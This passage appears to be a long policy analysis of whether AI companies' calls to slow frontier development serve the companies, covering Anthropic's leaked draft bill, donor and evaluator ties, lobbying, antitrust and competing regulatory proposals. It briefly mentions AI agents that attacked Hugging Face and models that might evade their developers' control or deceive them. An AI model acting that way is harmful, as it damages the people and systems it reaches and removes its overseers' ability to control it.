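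Critics also point to the timing of Amodei's essay, which he published ten weeks before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). On the cynical reading, investors who hear that a product is so powerful that its development must be slowed will want to own some of it. But AI shares fell after the essay, which is evidence against that reading. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson, who makes the accusation forcefully in a column for Townhall, also mentions a report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to its business. Investors can sue over dangers that a company hid from them, so a company about to sell shares has a legal reason to talk about danger whatever it believes. The timing is weak evidence of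 the company's motives because it fits too many explanations.

### Donors, evaluators and a marriage

The charge about donors matters more to campaigners, because many of them depend on those donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were early investors in Anthropic and are among the largest funders of AI safety groups. In a post on X, Bass (2026) described a loop in which the donors' Anthropic shares rise, their grants grow, the groups they fund spread more alarm, and the alarm leads to regulation that those groups help to run.

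Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of his column, which is a reason to check it. Readers can check some of the critics' claims against what the organisations have published about themselves.

| Claim | Who makes it | What the organisations have said |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister | The American Conservative | True. Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage, and Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement in 2017. He has since left Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. |
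| Open Philanthropy partly funds METR | The American Conservative | Partly confirmed. Open Philanthropy made grants in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. METR has named the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED, as its largest source. |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Bass | Contradicted. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. |
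| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round | Erickson in Townhall | Wrong. Anthropic's announcement in 2021 named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant. |

The family tie is therefore real, and anyone reading METR's work on Anthropic should know about it. It doesn't show that METR has softened a finding. METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents involved were OpenAI's, so that investigation is weak evidence of how METR would treat Anthropic.

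Bass also claims that Moskovitz's charitable foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. The foundation's tax returns should eventually show whether he is right, but foundations usually publish them a year or more late. Even if the figure is correct, the law doesn't let Moskovitz keep the gains on the foundation's shares for himself. Those gains can fund more grants, though, which gives groups hoping for grants a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

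The same donors also fund people who want to close Anthropic's main line of business, which weakens the argument that the loop is self-serving. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has given money to MIRI, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect his shares.

A more ordinary conflict of interest arises when a company pays its evaluator directly. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has far more to lose than METR does by annoying Anthropic, and critics who concentrate on METR are focusing on the wrong evaluator.

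### The draft bill that leaked in October

The best evidence that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving is the company's confirmation that it based a draft AI safety bill on a policy framework it had published in June. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft to congressional offices, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports the confirmation.

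Under the draft, the government could stop a dangerous model as follows:

1. An evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department but paid by the AI company, finds an imminent risk and reports it within 72 hours.
2. The department decides whether the model could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
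3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency may suspend it.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Whether the draft is consistent with that request depends on whether it is rigorous.

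Most of the policy specialists thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* were critical of the draft. Nathan Calvin believed it would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would take away state courts' power to suspend a dangerous model and require the federal government to meet a very hard test before suspending one. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, complained that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He was also surprised that the government would not license the auditors, who would then compete to offer the companies the least bothersome audit.

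Sacks had predicted different faults. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and expected every new model to be held up awaiting approval while China pulled ahead. Anthropic's draft had no such queue. It would have protected the company from governments much more clearly than from start-ups. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected this kind of capture. The former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos had already suggested, in The Tribune article *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, that Amodei's proposals might be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation.

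Anthropic had some reason to fear the executive branch. The Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might want to limit the shutdown power if they didn't trust the president to use it responsibly. That could explain why the draft makes the department go to a judge, but not why it also overrides the states.

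Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the damage threshold came from California law, that the draft would not affect lawsuits under state common law, and that the company would revise the section on state powers. The draft also let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which thezvi considered a big improvement on earlier bills. But thezvi pointed out that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen below the threshold, and did not find it reassuring that Anthropic regarded such terms as an acceptable compromise.

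On 30 November Amodei asked for much tougher terms. According to UA.News, he wanted federal minimum standards that states could exceed, licensed evaluators, a regulator with the power to ban a model's release, and continued liability for damage. The first three conflict with the October draft. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may ask for more in public than it presses for in private. Anthropic's next draft should help show which is true.

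### What the companies' defenders say

Amodei answered the charge in August, after an investor on Sacks's podcast claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might end up as the only private company in the world, which Anthropic denies. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), he wrote that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending, so they slow the leaders and leave room for smaller rivals. Whether an exemption works that way depends on the text of the rule, but his point is a fair answer to the assumption that every safety rule burdens start-ups.

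The most thorough defence was *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which the blogger Scott Alexander published the day before the draft leaked. One of his three arguments was that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI without promising to keep quiet, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

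A critic could reply that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. That might be a reason to check the wording of the questions, but the donors can't have bought the opinions of 1,580 researchers. The survey's main limitation is that it asked about danger, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still think Anthropic's bill is a bad one.

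Alexander's second argument was that the executives said all this before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Altman called for regulation of superhuman AI on his blog in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. These statements are strong evidence that the fear didn't begin as a sales technique, but weaker evidence about the executives' motives in 2026, because people who sincerely held a view when it required no sacrifice can interpret it to suit themselves once they run a company worth a trillion dollars.

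Finally, Alexander thought that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has considerable merit, because a company that tells voters its product might kill them invites them to ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 4 September, before Amodei had published his essay. However, a company that expects to be regulated anyway may sensibly try to help write the rules, and it needs to sound concerned to do that. All three arguments are much stronger evidence that executives believe in the danger than that they have chosen the best remedy for the public.

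The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, in UA.News's summary, that real capture happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and most of them are wary of the industry. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the general case in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers. He found that business tends to win on technical questions that few voters follow, and loses much of that advantage once voters start to pay attention.

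The leak partly supports Tabarrok, since Anthropic promised revisions within days of the publicity. But Anthropic had shown the draft to only a few offices, and without the leak there might have been no public argument. Voters can care a lot about whether Congress regulates AI and never hear whether evaluators need a licence or only have to register. Much of a rule's value to a company lies in details like that, which may get little public attention even when AI regulation is major news.

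### Which bills they backed, and where the money went

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that would give the state much less power to act before any harm had happened. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. The October draft's high bar for blocking a model is consistent with what Anthropic wanted two years earlier, when it was a much smaller company.

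In 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic annoyed the White House by lobbying members of Congress to vote against this, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. It also backed California's SB 53, which requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. OpenAI asked the federal government that spring to override state AI laws. By 9 September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national regulation and endorsing four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, though Bores accused OpenAI of working against mandatory audits elsewhere.

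Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), but the total doesn't show what it was lobbying for. A Newsquawk headline (2026) cited a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill on advanced AI. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic thought the bill too weak, which would count in its favour, or too strong, which would count against it.

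The election money is easier to interpret because the two sides fought over some of the same candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI, and its first target was Bores. According to a reporter quoted by thezvi, Meta put $65 million into politics and then, unusually, took back $25 million.

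On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The group was spending $450,000 to help Bores, according to *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, a post on Shitlist Pro, an anonymous blog hostile to Anthropic. If the donors to Leading the Future kept their pledges, they and Meta outspent Anthropic by about seven to one.

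This counts against the idea of a cartel, because Brockman was paying to defeat a candidate whom Anthropic's money was helping, and members of a cartel would normally want the same people in Congress. It also reflects poorly on OpenAI, which endorsed pacing while its president was funding opponents of regulation. It reflects better on Anthropic, because Bores later attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak, so some of the company's money probably went to a politician who wants to regulate it more strictly than it would like.

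### Separating motive from effect

Wei and colleagues suspected that some accusations of capture are self-serving, and *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of this too. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*). A leaked draft of an executive order that sought ways to override state AI laws blamed those laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*). Sacks could still be right about Anthropic despite all this, just as Amodei could be right about AI despite his shares.

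Like DuPont, large Chicago meatpackers supported a good rule for selfish reasons. They had backed federal inspection since 1891 because it got their meat into European markets, and when Congress extended it in 1906, they made sure the Treasury paid for it. Malone News tells the story as a warning about capture, since the law also burdened smaller packers, but Americans did get inspected meat. Conversely, an executive who sincerely believed that only careful companies should handle dangerous models might support a bad rule, such as a licence that only two or three companies could obtain. A legislator can therefore assess most of a bill without deciding whether its sponsors are sincere.

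Motive still matters for predicting what a company will do when nobody is watching, or when a rule starts to hurt its business. Statements about danger are nearly useless for this, because a sincere company and a calculating one would say the same things. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* observes that Anthropic's stance on safety has always suited its competitive interests, though it doesn't doubt the company's honesty. An observer needs cases where safety and profit conflict to tell whether a company is sincere.

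Sacks's own test, whether the companies will slow down without conditions, is a reasonable start. Slowing down alone, at a real sacrifice, would be good evidence that a company is sincere, but refusing would be harder to interpret, because the company might be greedy or might honestly expect a less careful rival to take its place. Anthropic has since delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, which is some evidence of sincerity, although outsiders can't tell how much it sacrificed.

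Other evidence would be more informative:

- The company supports a law that would delay its own next model, and goes on supporting it after falling behind a rival.
- It lets a regulator choose its evaluators and accepts that they may publish findings it dislikes.
- It asks for the same terms in private drafts as in public essays.
- It accepts liability for harm even when it has passed every audit.

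So far Anthropic has endorsed some of these terms in Amodei's November essay but left several of them out of the only private draft that has leaked. OpenAI's statement of the same day proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, but didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Campaigners could ask both companies to write their terms into a bill and publish it before showing it to Congress.

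## Checking a proposed rule for signs that it protects large companies

Seven questions help show whom a written rule would favour. They cover, in order, the rule's effects on AI development, its effects on competition between companies, and the other checks on companies that it leaves in place.

| Question | Design that protects large companies | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule restrict? | Everyone's rate of progress | A level of capability that followers may still reach |
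| Whom does it cover? | Every developer, whatever its size | Only developers above a high threshold |
| What does compliance cost? | A large fixed sum | A sum that grows with revenue |
| Who examines the companies? | An auditor the company picks and pays | A government body, or an auditor the government assigns |
| May rivals coordinate? | Yes, on how fast to go | Only to share safety information |
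| Does it override state law? | Yes, including stricter state laws | No, it sets a national minimum |
| Does liability remain? | Compliance is a defence in court | Injured people can still sue |

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later one irrelevant. If a rule covers only four companies, for example, its cost hardly matters to start-ups. A rule that protects large companies isn't proof of regulatory capture. Sometimes it is the safest rule available, and the best response is to offset its effect on competition.

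### Limits on pace and limits on capability

People who say a freeze would lock in today's leaders are often thinking of a different rule from those who say it would let everyone else catch up.

If a government slowed every AI company's progress by the same proportion, the leader's lead would grow when measured in months. Suppose a follower is six months behind and a law halves the speed of both companies. The gap in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present position.

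A ceiling on capability has nearly the opposite effect, because the leader must stop at the ceiling while everyone below it may continue. If the leader is already there, a company six months behind will catch up in about six months if it keeps its old pace. The two then compete on price, reliability and service. An established company still has advantages in those areas, but it can no longer offer a more capable model. The follower could slow down because there is no newer model to distil, or speed up because engineers leave the leader once it can't build more capable models.

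Followers can still catch up if the ceiling rises more slowly than they progress. If a regulator raised it at half the old speed of progress, the company in this example would need about twelve months to catch up instead of six. But if the ceiling were set below the leaders' existing models, followers could never legally match what the leaders already sell.

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. If only the largest companies slowed down, their lead in capability would shrink, so the critics are right about capability only if the slowdown also covers the companies behind them. They could be right about money in either case, since a leader that spends less on training has more left for price cuts and buying start-ups.

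Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's November proposals on different grounds. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that regulating only frontier companies, which can afford armies of lawyers, would let them write the rules and "close the club behind them". Such rules would bind Argil only if it trained models near the frontier, but they would bind the next company that tried to get there, so his objection is about the cost of entry. He also complained that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. That is a fair worry about any strong regulator, whether or not it favours large companies.

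### Coverage and the cost of compliance

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same whatever the company's size. If a required audit cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, while a company with $200 million would spend 10%, which could easily be all of its profit.

Legislators can exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That spares the $200 million company, but a company that reaches the threshold goes from paying nothing to paying 4% of its revenue for an audit. If its profit is a tenth of its revenue, the audit costs two-fifths of that profit. A company approaching the threshold might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has an auditor.

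A levy proportional to revenue would remove most of the jump. At 0.1%, the company at the threshold would pay $500,000 and the $50 billion company would pay $50 million, which together would cover both audits. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because auditing a company with one model should be cheaper than auditing a company with thirty.

A rule that applies only above a certain revenue might miss a dangerous developer, because a company can spend billions on training before it sells anything. A threshold based on computing catches that developer but reaches smaller companies as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $400 million today would cost $100 million in four years but face the same requirements.

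Legislators can combine the two measures. A Utah bill, HB 286, covered developers that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same computing threshold. A start-up that trains small models or builds products on other developers' models would fall outside both bills.

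### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied case of a technology rule that seemed to help large companies. It restricts what organisations may do with personal data and applies to organisations of every size, with a few exceptions.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. One week after, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, mostly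 because the shares of Google and Facebook grew.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They found that every large supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively little and so gained market share. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of the store and that new arrivals fell by half.

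These studies show that a rule can shift business towards large companies even if nobody designed it to. It is less clear how long the shift lasts. The study by Johnson and colleagues found that overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, although the increase persisted among advertising suppliers. That study counted how many websites used each supplier, not how much they paid. Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users. None of the three studies was designed to measure whether the gain in privacy was worth the loss of competition.

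The GDPR is also an imperfect guide to AI rules because it covers millions of small organisations, whereas most frontier bills cover only the largest developers. But buyers might respond to both in the same way. Websites may have kept Google because a well-known supplier seemed less likely to get them into trouble. For the same reason, a hospital might buy an AI system from a large company with a certified auditor, even if the law exempted smaller companies.

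### Who does the examining

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested how much it matters that a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned the auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

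The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, and counting dust particles is much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developer. But it is good evidence that how auditors are paid and assigned can determine whether their audits can be trusted. The dispute over which evaluators have ties to AI companies would matter less if the companies had no say in choosing their evaluators.

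An examiner also needs the power to act on what it finds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework under which a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre could not stop models from being released before it had finished evaluating them. The institute also questions the plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch, because with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent.

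Licensing auditors can also protect large companies. If the government licensed only a few expensive audit firms, large developers might book most of their time and leave a newcomer waiting. Legislators could require auditors to take developers in the order they apply.

### Agreements between rivals, and the September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country with a paid subscription. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. If rivals agree to improve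 their products more slowly than competition would force them to, subscribers get less for their money.

The plaintiffs' complaint is about private agreements. Altman had said that OpenAI could start work without waiting for the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law, and American courts protect that sort of lobbying anyway.

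The court has since made at least one ruling. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling keeps the companies together as defendants but does not settle whether they agreed to anything.

Proving an agreement may be hard. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a plaintiff needs more than evidence that rivals behaved alike, and these companies have not behaved very much alike. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. But public statements can form part of an illegal agreement, and the companies' plans to set standards together under the White House accord give the plaintiffs more to investigate.

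Antitrust lawyers distinguish between sharing information about a danger and agreeing to compete less because of it. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI how to bypass a model's safeguards, but it would be legally risky for the two to agree on when to release their next models.

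Good intentions don't make an agreement of that second kind legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, because it feared that cheap engineers would put up unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Companies can also break the law by agreeing to delay a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the Commission accepted some of the companies' other joint work, such as agreeing on the shape of the pipe used to refill the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

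A shared safety standard falls between these cases because it can serve a real safety purpose and also slow everyone down. If Congress or an agency sets the standard, the companies have much less to agree on in private. A waiver would pass this part of the check if it covered only the exchange of safety information, but not if it covered limits on progress.

### State law and lawsuits over harm

A federal law can set a national minimum that states may exceed, or it can stop states from regulating the subject. The FRONTIER Act has moved from the second approach towards the first. As introduced in July, its section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws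 survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision will need a way to decide which of two laws is more protective if, for example, one requires stricter audits and the other requires faster incident reports.

One argument for a single national AI law is that it would help small companies. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues for one federal law, on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. The CCIA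 estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster use of AI that the group assumed.

The argument that fifty different state laws would burden small businesses is fairly strong for laws that cover every app, such as rules on checking users' ages. It is weak for frontier safety laws with high thresholds, because only large companies have to follow them. A legislator who hears this argument should ask which small businesses, if any, the state law covers.

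Supporters of state power disagree about where it matters most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi would let Congress override state laws on deepfakes and child safety but not on frontier models. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave deepfakes and child safety to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks. But he objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

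Liability is easy to overlook because a single clause can remove it. The US federal law on medical devices has a clause overriding state requirements, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that this clause stops most patients from suing under state law over a device that passed the government's full approval process. The federal law on prescription drugs has no such clause, and a year later the court let a woman keep the damages she had won from a drug company, although the government had approved the drug's label.

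Large AI companies have the most users and the most money to lose, so they would usually gain most from a shield against lawsuits. A small company might need that protection more, since a single judgment could bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would address that risk while still compensating injured people.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. The details below come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and UA.News.

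1. Companies assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and a regulator can block training, internal use or release.
3. Embedded evaluators check safety work from inside the company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait, and there are narrow exceptions for safety work.
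5. A regulator can stop a company from training or deploying a model that has reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing.

The waiting period limits the pace of development, which would ordinarily preserve the companies' ranking. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, because it would stop AI from speeding up its own development out of control. Its effect on competition depends on what "more capable" is measured against. If every company must wait whenever it beats its own last model, they all slow down, but if only a model that beats the whole industry triggers the wait, only the leader does. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader-only wait could erase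 much of the lead. It would not usually delay the leader by the full 60 to 90 days, because its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

The fifth principle is a ceiling that a company can pass by proving its safeguards. This is the part of the proposals most likely to protect companies like Anthropic, because good safeguards have large fixed costs. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, UA.News reports. A newcomer that reached the same capability with 80 employees would have to match that standard or stop. The rule may still be worth keeping, because the danger from a stolen model doesn't depend on the size of its owner. The government could offset the disadvantage to newcomers by giving them access to secure data centres at cost.

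On most of the other questions, Amodei chose the design that protects large companies less. The government would do the examining itself or license the examiners, states would keep most of their powers, and obeying the law would not excuse a careless company. It is less clear how many companies the rules would cover, because "near the frontier" could mean five or fifty, and the November essay leaves specific thresholds to a regulator.

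Zvi agrees with Amodei on state law and liability but doubts that the examinations would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also believes companies have not given embedded evaluators full employee access, because they want to guard trade secrets. If he is right, the proposals could protect large companies by reassuring the public while requiring little of the companies, even without keeping newcomers out.

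Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the essay, Gupta reports, but the rise doesn't by itself show that investors expected the rules to help the company. The essay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell that day, so investors were reacting to more than the proposals on regulation.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

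A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. For the first threshold, the company would have to show that people can monitor what the model is doing.

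The proposal sets a rising ceiling, so it would let companies that are behind catch up if they could meet the same tests. In that respect, it protects large companies less than a general slowdown would. Most of the other questions can't be answered yet because the proposal has no plan for enforcement.

OpenAI proposes to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next pieces, and lower is better. The figure depends on which text the company uses and how its software divides that text into pieces, so two companies can get different figures for equally capable models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that comparing companies is difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.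 According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

A measure that only the company can calculate would leave the company examining itself. A regulator could fix this by keeping a secret set of texts and running every model on it with the same software. The regulator would also need to test what models can do when they reason or use tools.

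The proposal is also the most exposed to antitrust law of the four considered here. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the careful ones at a disadvantage. But if companies capped the capability of their products through standards that no government imposed, those standards would closely resemble the private agreement that the September plaintiffs allege. A law setting the same limits would mostly remove that problem.

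### Illinois's SB 315

We can apply the check to SB 315, an Illinois law that restricts very little. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists it among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. These laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and SB 315 also requires outside audits. None of these requirements limits how capable AI systems can be or how fast companies develop them, so SB 315 neither preserves the ranking of companies nor lets those that are behind catch up.

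SB 315 could favour large companies through its audits, because their cost is largely fixed. The audits' effect on competition depends on which developers are covered and who chooses the auditor. A reader can learn little about either from Anthropic's support for SB 315. Disclosure probably helps outsiders more than it helps the companies. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, anyone it harms can cite the plan in court.

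Federal legislation is the larger threat to SB 315. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state rules in much the same areas. Trahan's revision would let the Illinois audits stand if they were more protective than the federal ones. A company could support the Illinois law and still benefit from a weaker federal law that replaced it, which is a reason to check the two together.

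### A full global stop

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for a global stop, and it does well on several of the seven questions. Governments would carry out the inspections, the countries would set the limits themselves, and the companies would not need to coordinate.

It would protect the owners of existing models from new competitors. A treaty could require those owners to license their models to rivals at a regulated price, though every extra copy would make theft easier. It could also tax the owners' profits.

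The duty to move chips into monitored facilities would cover many universities and start-ups that train nothing dangerous. They would have to rent space from whoever ran the facilities, most likely the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could therefore gain power over small AI developers even if the stop ended their own frontier research. Public facilities, or a duty to rent space to everyone on equal terms, would reduce that risk.

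Even so, the leading companies would probably lose more by giving up their next models than they would gain from a protected market for old ones. A bigger worry for supporters is a partial ban, in which governments stop new entrants from training large models but keep granting exceptions to companies that already train them.

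## Estimating how long a US slowdown could last before China led

A slowdown that binds only American companies uses up their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei wrote in his September essay that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes that passage and recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

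An estimate depends on the current US lead, how fast American companies would progress during the slowdown, and how fast Chinese companies would progress. Most of the public argument is about the current lead, but the speed of Chinese progress can matter just as much.

### How far ahead the US is

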